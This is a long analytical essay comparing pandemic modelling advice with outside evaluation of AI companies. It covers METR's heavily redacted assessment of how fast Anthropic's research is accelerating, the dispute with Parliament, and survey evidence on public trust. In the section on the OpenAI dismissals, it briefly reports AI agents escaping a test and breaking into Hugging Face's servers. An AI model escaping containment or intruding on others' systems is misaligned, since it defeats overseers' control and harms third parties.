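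Eglen's check came nearly three months after the decision to lock down. In March, the only quick way to check Imperial's model was to compare it with another group's model.

### Several groups, one statement

SPI-M-O made such comparisons routinely. In *A consensus of evidence*, Medley recalls that members asked each other to "tell me why I'm wrong" so often that they shortened it to TMWIW. Modellers choose which data to use and how to build the model, and he notes that the assumptions of many published models already contain the results. A group that has made different choices is more likely to notice this.

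Medley considers it essential that the groups had the same data, because they could then trace a disagreement to the models. But sharing data also means that having several groups protects less against mistakes. If each of three groups has a one in ten chance of a serious mistake, and the mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong only one time in a thousand. If the mistake is in data they all use, they will all be wrong one time in ten.

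The modelling groups did not start out equal. On 16 March 2020 Ferguson obtained approval for the modelling group to use NHS England's hospital reports. Imperial received them from then on, and he believes LSHTM did too, but other groups had to wait. Modellers at Exeter and Manchester told the Inquiry that the larger groups had dominated. Ferguson denies that Imperial controlled the data and says that no other country involved as many groups. But he says that in mid-February, Imperial and LSHTM had the only well-developed models SPI-M-O was using to study restrictions. Ministers therefore had few independent checks when they most needed them.

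Waiting for several groups to agree also took time. Imperial published its first estimate of the virus's fatality rate on 11 February, but SPI-M-O did not include one in its consensus statement until after 1 March. Ferguson blames the delay on a requirement for comparable estimates from several independent groups. At the four-day doubling time he later estimated for mid-March, infections would grow about 27-fold in the 19 days between those dates. Ministers might not have acted sooner on an earlier consensus, since Imperial's estimate was already public, but they would have had less reason to treat Imperial's estimate as one team's opinion.

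In March, SAGE compromised by adopting Imperial's fatality estimates as its reasonable worst case. Ferguson thinks this may have contributed to the slow response, because people assume a worst case is unlikely. Imperial's estimates turned out to be about right, but the caution behind the delay was still reasonable. In early February nobody could be sure the estimates were right, and a rule that quickly accepts one group's correct estimates will also quickly accept its mistakes.

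In October 2021, two Commons committees criticised the scientific advisers and the government for groupthink and a "slow and gradualist approach" to restrictions. Ferguson rejects the charge of groupthink and suggests that the minutes encouraged this charge by emphasising consensus. But he says the unprecedented cost of long-term suppression may have made SAGE reluctant to recommend it without more data. Medley says that SPI-M-O had to guard against groupthink, but that stopping competition between the groups from wrecking the consensus was just as big a problem.

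Neither man is an independent judge of this. Ferguson admits that he, Medley and John Edmunds presented their own or their colleagues' modelling to SAGE and were also expected to give SAGE critical strategic advice.

### Modelling without knowing the aim

Several modelling groups can agree and still share a wrong guess about what the government wants. Medley told the Inquiry that ministers and officials did not share their policies for managing the pandemic in 2020, or say what outcome they would count as a success. Modellers had to guess the government's future decisions because, as Medley put it, "We can't put 'nothing' into the model." The uncertainty they reported depended on those guesses.

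Ferguson gives an example of the consequences of this. Before 2020, UK pandemic planners had never aimed to keep demand within the NHS's capacity, and they assumed, sometimes without saying so, that doctors would ration care severely. If SAGE had known from the outset that the government would not accept overwhelmed hospitals, he thinks it might have concluded "a little faster" that the epidemic had to be suppressed.

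The Cabinet Office began sending people to SPI-M-O's meetings in January 2021. The modellers then learned that ministers wanted to avoid another major surge in the next six months, so they could advise lifting restrictions slowly enough to measure the effect of each step. Medley accepts that officials had understandable reasons not to discuss every option openly, but he was asking them to share the options with the modellers, which they could have done without telling the public.

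### METR inside Anthropic

During the pandemic, the government held much of the evidence and had an interest in giving it to modellers. An AI company holds the evidence about its own research, and outsiders see what it chooses to show them. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed example so far.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

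*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It relied on Anthropic's records of how they had performed, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team held this view, but not all. Several figures lie behind it or beside it:

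| Estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | A judgement from all the evidence, including what Anthropic redacted |
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Uncertainty in each model's score |
| Benchmark index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Different choices, such as how task difficulty is distributed |
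| Benchmark index, models from all developers | 1.4 times | No range given |

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figure of 1.4 is below the main interval, which did not allow for a change in which models METR included. METR suggested two explanations. Anthropic's older scores may be too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make their scores the less reliable ones. Most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa, so the benchmarks alone cannot show whether the pace has doubled or hardly changed.

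METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It was much less certain of its guess that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share.

In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This seems hard to reconcile with a doubling of overall progress, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the two figures are compatible. AI progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If each contributed half of the earlier progress, and computing power kept growing at the same rate, algorithmic progress would have to triple for the total to double:

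0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, tripling algorithmic progress takes nine times (3²) as much work. Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten times because the easiest discoveries run out sooner.

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, so an outsider could make this check. The check is weak, since METR treated the Slack polls as very loose evidence and different assumptions about the value of experiments would give a different answer. The calculation shows that both figures could be right, but it cannot confirm either.

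### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, but METR could disclose the removals and whether any finding depended on the missing material. METR stated that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's main conclusions about risk, although METR could share the conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up.

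METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of progress in algorithms, details of forecasts, and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research. The reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration are also missing. METR acknowledged that this left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Readers who rely on METR's judgement need to know what might have influenced it. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work. It also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making its models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion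 on this, and the decision prevented it from reaching one.

Some evidence suggests that METR was willing to criticise Anthropic. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access three months later.

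### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's risk report allows a rare comparison between what a company told the public and what it told an evaluator. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that a true figure above two seemed plausible.

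METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, and the company had a reason to favour a lower figure. But "not yet by a factor of 2" would also be true if the acceleration were 1.2. Readers could not tell from it that the estimate was almost 2, or that Anthropic thought the true figure might have passed 2.

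The line matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the rate of AI progress as a threshold. In Cotra's summary, the company crosses it when capabilities improve, or are expected to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this early warning threshold.

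Cotra goes further and argues that by November Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. The published figures do not settle this. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate of progress, but METR compared recent progress with a 19-month average from a period that may have been unusually slow. METR's guess about AI's share also implies that AI alone had not quite doubled the pace. Anthropic wrote in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. To decide who is right, outsiders would most need the evidence on AI's share, which Anthropic redacted.

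### How the estimate was reported

The summary line of an Associated Press story, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026), gave the pace as "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". It left out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

Writers who did include the range gave it different meanings. METR had said only that it would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, labelled the range a confidence interval ("CI"), which suggests a statistical calculation that METR had not made. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, described it as the factor by which the pace might increase further. That would mean progress could reach almost six times its old rate (1.9 × 3), a far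 more alarming claim than METR's.

Readers also had to guess what the redacted evidence showed. Mowshowitz inferred that METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. Someone who distrusts AI companies' talk of rapid progress could equally suppose that the hidden evidence was weaker. The published report doesn't contain enough to show that either inference is wrong.

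Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded on X that AI was speeding up the company's research but it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

### Parliament asks for the full text

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. He gave the company until 4 December to supply it or justify each redaction.

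Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. In a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, gave one general reason for all the redactions, which was that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions made them hard to verify, calling this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

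Byrne replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that reasons for not publishing something do not justify refusing to show it privately to a committee with a duty to scrutinise it. He added that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

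Byrne's distinction is a good one because MPs do not build AI models, so showing them the evidence would speed up Anthropic's competitors only if it leaked. White's letter did not address confidential disclosure, which Byrne had not yet explicitly requested, so Anthropic may still have an answer. Anthropic has seen the evidence and can judge whether METR interpreted it well, but if the committee relied on Anthropic's agreement with METR's interpretation, it would be taking the word of the company it is trying to scrutinise.

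### The case for withholding evidence

Every additional organisation that holds an AI company's secrets gives attackers another target, so leaks are a real possibility. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public AI models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, other attackers systematically probed its systems and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

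Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety evidence private: malicious actors could use it, or it is commercially sensitive. The company's solution is to give evaluators the kind of access its employees have and let them publish their conclusions.

The reason Anthropic gave for the METR redactions is also partly a safety argument. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for AI companies to slow down, and publishing a faster way to do research would speed them up. But a company that cared only about staying ahead of its competitors would make the same redactions, so outsiders cannot infer the motive from them.

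*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), published before the Anthropic assessment, argues against relying on evaluators' private judgement while the science is so undeveloped. Companies do not yet make standard claims about risk that an auditor could verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. Accountants have largely agreed on how to count a sale, so an accountant can vouch for books that the public never sees. METR's benchmark estimate, by contrast, ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its choice of analysis. When reasonable methods give such different results, other researchers need to see the evidence to argue about the method.

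This does not require publishing everything. A description of a training technique could help a competitor a great deal, but a graph of its effect on research speed, with the technique unnamed, would help much less. Even a graph might reveal that a line of research is worth copying, and METR may have proposed such compromises. But Anthropic explained all the redactions in one sentence, so readers cannot tell which ones it had strong reasons for.

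### Why another group cannot rerun METR's work

Late in the pandemic, every SPI-M-O group had access to the same data. A modeller who doubted Imperial's estimate could fit a different model to the same hospital admissions, and from the end of April 2020 anyone could download CovidSim. Much of AI evaluation is similarly open, because anyone who can pay for access to a released model can rerun a public benchmark on it.

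METR's central finding depended on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz observes that the public models' scores alone were compatible with a single jump when Mythos appeared and no lasting change in pace. The internal models' scores made that explanation much harder to defend. An outside group can recalculate the trend from the published scores, but it cannot test the internal models whose scores distinguish a jump from an acceleration.

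Medley says that scientific evidence can and should be public, while advice includes a subjective interpretation of it. METR's assessment is unusual because the interpretation is public but most of the important evidence is private. SAGE fell short of Medley's standard for the first months of 2020, but it eventually published its papers. Anthropic has not said whether or when it will release what it redacted.

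### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees to explain the data and point out what is missing. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026), but did not disclose what the information was.

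The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further details.

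Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation found clear breaches of its policies.

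Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can be authorised to speak to an evaluator and still send it something that company rules forbid, and a company can enforce those rules more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Outsiders cannot say whether the punishment was fair without knowing what the researchers shared.

The effect on other employees does not depend on who is right. The three researchers fear that the company's messages about their dismissal have discouraged open disagreement about safety. Staff who are unsure what they are allowed to say may say less than they could. The academics on SPI-M-O could tell a minister that the evidence was bad without risking their salaries, because they were employed by universities, which Medley says generally supported their work. METR's fifteen or so interviews at Anthropic were with employees of the company it was assessing, and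 if any of them held something back, no confidence interval would reflect it.

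## What happened to public trust, and why

The share of American adults who were at least fairly confident that scientists would act in the public's interest fell from 87% in April 2020 to 77% in October 2025. Critics of the epidemic modellers think exaggerated projections contributed to this fall. Modellers reply that politicians and journalists misquoted their scenarios, and that people then blamed the models for decisions ministers had made. Surveys can't measure how much of the fall was due to modelling, but they show whose trust fell and when, which makes some explanations more likely than others.

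### Whose trust fell

The American figures come from the Pew Research Center, which put the same question to the public before, during and after the pandemic. Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, report the share with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. Each party's figure includes people who lean towards it:

| | Jan 2019 | Apr 2020 | Nov 2020 | Dec 2021 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2025 |
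|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 86% | 87% | 84% | 77% | 73% | 77% |
| Republicans | 82% | 85% | 77% | 63% | 61% | 65% |
| Democrats | 91% | 91% | 91% | 90% | 86% | 90% |

Nearly all of the lasting loss was among Republicans. The share with a great deal of confidence fell from 27% in January 2019 to 13% in October 2025. Among Democrats, it rose from 43% in January 2019 to 55% in November 2020, then fell to 44% by October 2025.

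The timing makes it less likely that epidemic models were the main cause. The Imperial and IHME projections were most prominent in spring 2020. Republican confidence fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021, but only eight points of that fall came before November 2020. The other 14 came during a year dominated by vaccines, arguments over vaccine mandates and a change of president. However, people can only see that a projection was wrong after the date it refers to, so some of the damage from the models could have come late.

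Pearson (2026) notes in *The surprising truth about trust in science*, a *Nature* feature, that Americans' confidence in police officers, business leaders and elected officials fell between 2020 and 2023, much as their confidence in scientists did. This suggests that epidemic modelling alone does not explain the loss of confidence in scientists.

Some of the gap between the parties also comes from people changing party. The political scientist James Druckman told Pearson that over several decades, groups with less trust in science have moved towards the Republicans and groups with more trust have moved towards the Democrats. This can lower the Republican average without anyone changing their mind about scientists, but it can't change the national average. Since that fell by ten points, many people must also have changed their minds.

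Hyde (2026), in *Political polarization of trust in science*, argues that the pandemic continued a long-running polarisation in which both trust and distrust grew. Pew's figures fit this account up to November 2020, by which time Democrats had become more confident and Republicans less. They fit it less well now, because Democrats have lost that gain while Republicans' confidence has not recovered.

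The loss of trust was much smaller in Britain. Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2025* (2025) found that 81% of British adults trusted scientists to tell the truth, two points more than in 2024 and 18 more than in 1997. The figure was 93% among Labour supporters, 88% among Greens, 87% among Conservatives and 68% among supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. Ipsos interviewed only 1,022 people, so each party's figure is rough. If 200 of them supported Reform UK, that group's margin of error would be about six points, still much smaller than the gap between Reform UK and the other parties.

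The Policy Institute at King's College London and the charity Sense about Science found a similar divide in September 2026, in a larger study that surveyed more than 4,000 adults. Times Higher Education's *Reform UK voters feel scientists are not ‘on their side’* reports that 32% of Reform UK supporters felt scientists were on their side, compared with 50% of Conservatives, 60% of Labour supporters and 71% of Greens.

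Another British survey, *Britain talks trust in science* (Herrick, Tryl and Henderson, 2026), is much gloomier. It reports that 34% of Britons trust science "a lot", down from 63% in 2020. The 2020 figure comes from a different organisation's telephone survey, which also covered Northern Ireland, and people may answer an interviewer more favourably than they answer a form. Its interviews took place in October and November 2020, when the pandemic may still have been keeping trust unusually high. The share of Britons who trust science a lot has probably fallen, but by less than 29 points. Only 2% say they do not trust science at all.

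In Britain, whether trust in scientists fell notably depended on who employed them. Ipsos' *Views on scientists and researchers* compares how far people in 2019 and 2025 trusted scientists to follow the rules of their profession. Trust in scientists who work for the government fell from 76% to 69%, and trust in those who work for private companies fell from 57% to 48%. Trust in university scientists was 87% in 2025, with no notable change. Most of SPI-M-O's modellers worked at universities, but viewers usually saw their results on a government slide, presented by a government adviser beside a minister.

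### What people thought of the models

Few surveys asked about modelling itself. *Public awareness of and opinions on the use of mathematical transmission modelling* (McCabe and Donnelly, 2023) reports a July 2021 survey of 504 people from an online panel chosen to resemble the UK population and 202 people who found the survey through Twitter. Respondents rated, from 1 to 10, how reliable the use of models in public health policy was before the pandemic and how reliable it was during the pandemic.

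The panel's average rating rose from 6.3 for the period before the pandemic to 6.9 for the pandemic. Forty per cent of the panel gave a higher rating for the pandemic and 15% gave a lower one. Over the same period, the share with no trust at all in government advice on public health rose from 10% to 25%. Many respondents explained that they trusted the scientists but not the politicians. One wrote that the government "didn't always listen to scientists", the opposite of complaining that modellers had too much influence.

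This is the best direct evidence the modellers have, but it has several weaknesses. Respondents recalled in 2021 what they had thought in 2019, and they answered before the Omicron scenarios. The researchers also had a stake in the result, since their affiliations include the Imperial College centre where Neil Ferguson works. Most importantly, a high rating doesn't show that people understood the models. Someone who thought the slide showing 4,000 deaths a day was a reliable forecast, and never checked it, might have given modelling a 9.

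Still, the average rating did not fall, as we would expect if failed projections had badly damaged the reputation of modelling by the summer of 2021. Among the Twitter respondents, who followed the subject more closely, 39% raised their rating and 26% lowered it.

### What experiments can show

Surveys measure trust while many things are changing at once. In an experiment, researchers can show people texts that differ in only one respect, so any difference in trust comes from that change.

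van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, used this method to test whether admitting uncertainty makes people trust a number less. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, in this case 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw no range but read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". These were the average ratings:

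| | Estimate only | Estimate and range | Estimate and verbal hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The researchers measured effects in standard deviations, which scale each difference by how much people's ratings vary. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.17 standard deviations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The verbal hedge lowered it by 0.75. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 77% of the people who saw only the estimate trusted it more than the average person who read the hedge. For the range, the figure was about 57%, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect.

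The hedge also lowered trust in the writers by 0.28 standard deviations, but the range did not affect it. In a second experiment, which used only the unemployment figure, neither the hedge nor the range significantly reduced trust in the source.

An uncertain number deserves less trust, so a drop in trust isn't necessarily a bad result. But readers who saw the hedge could not tell whether the estimate might be wrong by 5% or by 50%, and some may have assumed the worst. The follow-up study *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* again found that a general admission of uncertainty lowered trust in the information more than a range did. It recommends against replacing a range with a phrase such as "there is some uncertainty around this figure".

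These experiments support putting ranges in official statistics but are a less certain guide to epidemic projections. The unemployment range in the first experiment extended only about 5% either side of the estimate, whereas the LSHTM scenarios for Omicron ran from 25,000 to 75,000 deaths. A projection also depends on how people behave after it is made.

*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments on COVID-19 projections with more than 6,000 Americans. The experiments varied how a text described the uncertainty and which politicians criticised the science. Emphasising the uncertainty in projections reduced trust in some contexts, while playing it down could raise support. However, *Media Representations of Science during the First Wave of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of news and social media in Ireland,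 cites this work as evidence that playing down uncertainty can damage trust later if the projections prove wrong.

This gives a health minister in a crisis a bad incentive. A confident projection wins support for a policy this week, when the minister needs it, and any loss of trust may come months later and fall on somebody else.

Petersen and colleagues found a related trade-off in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021). In experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, open descriptions of a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take it, and it lowered their trust. An official who cares only about immediate uptake therefore has a reason to leave out the drawbacks, but not to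 offer vague reassurance instead.

People's existing beliefs may also affect how they react to uncertainty. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, hypothesise that stating uncertainty reduces trust more when the evidence supports what the reader already thinks. A supporter of lockdowns, for example, would dislike caveats on a study showing that lockdowns worked. However, in earlier experiments by Van der Bles and colleagues, prior beliefs affected how much people trusted a fact but not how they reacted to its uncertainty.

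None of these experiments recreates the pandemic, because participants only read a short text and answered questions straight afterwards. They did not hear a frightening projection, lose their job in the lockdown that followed, and then learn that officials had broken the rules. The surveys cover people who experienced all of these events together, so no survey can separate the effect of the projection from the effects of the other events.

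Kreps and Kriner found that criticism from Democratic politicians damaged trust more than criticism from Republicans, possibly because people expected Democrats to defend the scientists. So the effect of a failed projection may depend on who points out the failure, and in real life politicians choose which failures to talk about.

### Were the modellers to blame?

The critics say the public heard enormous death tolls as predictions, saw that they did not happen and concluded that scientists exaggerate. Focus groups held by Herrick and colleagues offer some support for this. Some participants said that scientific information during the pandemic had sounded more "definite" than it really was, and that this had left them more sceptical. Britons on average also considered the scientists who worked on the pandemic less competent and less transparent than other scientists. Pearson reports that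 Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a specialist in science communication, thinks scientists lost some trust by failing to explain that new research might change their conclusions.

But when the focus groups explained their doubts, they mainly talked about how fast the vaccines had appeared and how often the advice had changed, not about projected death tolls. People may have formed an impression of false certainty partly from models and later forgotten the details, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

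The modellers say that people disliked the restrictions and blamed the science used to justify them. Jamieson supports this explanation, saying that people often object to the policies that follow from science rather than to the science itself. The clearest evidence comes from Herrick and colleagues' comparison of two groups of British voters, which they call Rooted Patriots and Dissenting Disruptors. Rooted Patriots are patriotic, feel overlooked by politicians and are especially alert to threats. Dissenting Disruptors distrust institutions and highly value personal freedom.

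Rooted Patriots, who were among the strongest supporters of long lockdowns, think better of the pandemic's scientists than of scientists in general. Dissenting Disruptors think worse of them, and those who saw no separation between the scientists and the government were the most suspicious. Both groups saw the same press conferences, so if inaccurate models had been the main cause of the distrust, both should have lost trust. Their attitudes to authority and lockdowns explain the difference better.

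Ipsos also found that the share of people in the UK who think scientists adjust their findings to get the answers they want fell from 31% in 2019 to 24% in 2025. This weakens the critics' case, because the share would more likely have risen if the public had learned from the pandemic that modellers inflate their numbers.

The modellers therefore have the better case on the size of the effect. Most of the American loss of trust came after the most famous projections and was concentrated in one party. In Britain, general trust in scientists survived. But their account doesn't clear the modellers completely, because the quality of a model and the unpopularity of a policy are not separate causes of distrust. When Boris Johnson used an outdated worst case to justify a lockdown in October 2020, he gave people who already opposed lockdowns a good reason to distrust the evidence too. *Public views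 of coronavirus science and scientists* also concludes that, at key points in the pandemic, officials might not have made clear how uncertain the modelled scenarios were.

### Who would people believe about AI?

The first account of a new AI model's dangers usually comes from the company that built it, and company scientists came last in Ipsos's 2025 survey:

| Scientists who work for | Share of people who trust them to follow the rules |
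|---|---|
| Universities | 87% |
| Charities | 84% |
| Environmental groups | 77% |
| The government | 69% |
| Pharmaceutical companies | 60% |
| Other private companies | 48% |

If people think about AI the same way, they would trust a university or a non-profit such as METR more than a government body such as the AI Security Institute, and a developer least. But the survey asked about following professional rules, not reporting risks, and most people have never heard of METR.

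Many Americans also distrust companies and the government on AI. In a Pew survey from August 2024, about six in ten adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly, and about as many had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. The survey is more than two years old, and people who distrust a company's products may still believe its warnings. A company that says its own model is dangerous appears to be speaking against its interests, which could make it more convincing, but some people took Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview for marketing.

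Party politics could especially affect how people receive warnings from a government. Only 4% of Reform UK supporters trust government ministers to tell the truth, compared with 33% of Labour supporters. If a minister announced the AI Security Institute's next finding, many people might judge it by their opinion of the minister, as they did with the pandemic slides.

The experiments on uncertainty are more encouraging for AI evaluators, because an evaluation result, like an unemployment estimate, describes something that already exists. Giving a moderate range around the result might reduce trust in the evaluator only slightly or not at all. But the unemployment range in the first experiment was narrow, whereas METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Readers might accept the narrow range as honest but take one as wide as METR's to mean that METR has no idea.

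Evaluators may also have to choose which readers to please. Herrick and colleagues found that two thirds of Britons would rather get clear, actionable advice from scientists than an explanation of the trade-offs. This preference was much weaker among people with little trust in science, and those with the least trust were more likely than others to want to hear about the limits of the evidence. A report that leaves out its limits to sound clear may therefore put off the readers who are hardest to convince.

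### Crying wolf

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People who remember such episodes may be slower to believe the next warning. The opposite mistake is to tell the public that a model is safe and then have to withdraw that assurance.

A simple calculation shows how much trust each mistake should cost. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a source is accurate or that it misjudges risks by a factor of ten. The source says there is a 10% chance of a serious AI-enabled attack this year, and no attack happens. This outcome had a probability of 90% if the source was accurate and 99% if the true risk was 1%. The reader's confidence in the source should therefore fall from 50% to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%. The same method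 gives the other results:

| What the source said | What happened | Confidence that the source is accurate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% risk this year | No attack | 48% |
| 10% risk, in each of ten separate years | No attack in any year | 28% |
| 10% risk, but the reader heard "95%" | No attack | 5% |
| 1% risk this year | An attack | 9% |

One warning that doesn't come true should barely affect trust if people heard the probability. If a headline turned that probability into a near certainty, a year without the event destroys the source's credibility, even though the source was never wrong. A reassurance that proves false is also very damaging, because an accurate source would hardly ever give one. On these assumptions, a company that wrongly calls a serious risk negligible loses more trust from one attack than a company that keeps warning of a 10% risk loses from ten years without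 an attack.

The calculation assumes that nobody acts on the warning. If companies repair their software in response, a quiet year is even weaker evidence against the source. It also assumes that readers update their beliefs correctly, but they may just remember that the experts were wrong.

People seem willing to forgive a change of advice when they can see the reason. When McCabe and Donnelly asked their panel how they felt about the government changing its advice because of new scientific evidence, 44% said this increased their trust, 42% said it made no difference and 13% said it reduced their trust. Some who objected complained of mixed messages, or of changes so frequent that they no longer knew what to believe. In Ireland, inconsistent scientific statements caused immediate frustration in the news and on social media, but many articles softened this frustration by explaining that scientific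 knowledge is always provisional.

People may be less forgiving in practice than they say in a survey. Respondents also knew from the question that new evidence had prompted the change. When an AI company revises its view of a model's risks, the public often can't see the evidence and may suspect that the company knew all along.

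## Reporting practices that could carry over

Pandemic modellers tried several ways of reporting a result together with its uncertainty and the conditions it depends on. Climate scientists and medical researchers had already developed others. Researchers have rarely tested whether these practices improved decisions. Most of the evidence shows only that people used them or that they exposed mistakes.

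### Forecast hubs

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub had every team answer the same questions in the same format, before anyone knew the outcome. Its combined forecast was more reliable than most of the individual models, and public scoring showed how badly the case forecasts failed during waves. A hub can also pass questions between officials and modellers. In the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, Rebecca Borchering says the US scenario hub helped by doing this and by combining the modellers' answers, though she is not a neutral source because she has co-written several studies for that hub.

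AI forecasters already publish dated predictions, as Ajeya Cotra did for time horizons in January 2026. But they often answer different questions, so nobody can combine their answers or score them against each other. A forecasting hub could ask them all to predict the 50% time horizon METR will publish for the best model released before July 2027. The question would have to name the task suite, because METR's estimate of the doubling time fell when it changed its suite.

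The main obstacle is having too few outcomes to check forecasts against. The US hub received new death counts from 50 states every week, while an AI hub might settle 20 questions a year. If a team's 95% intervals contained the outcome only 70% of the time, the chance that at least 19 of 20 would contain it would be below 1%, so the hub would soon notice the problem. If the true figure were 90%, the chance would be 39%, and the hub could take years to notice. It would take longer still if one unexpected jump in AI progress made many of the forecasts miss together.

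Employees of AI companies may also know how an unreleased model performs. A hub would have to require forecasters to disclose such knowledge, or it would reward them for inside information rather than forecasting skill.

### Scenarios with a stated purpose

Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, argue that modellers should decide what a set of scenarios is for before choosing what to vary. They distinguish six purposes. The AI examples here are illustrative:

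| Purpose | What differs between scenarios | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision making | The action taken | Releasing a model to everyone or to selected companies |
| Sensitivity analysis | Uncertain factors, to see which matters most | A larger computing budget or better tools |
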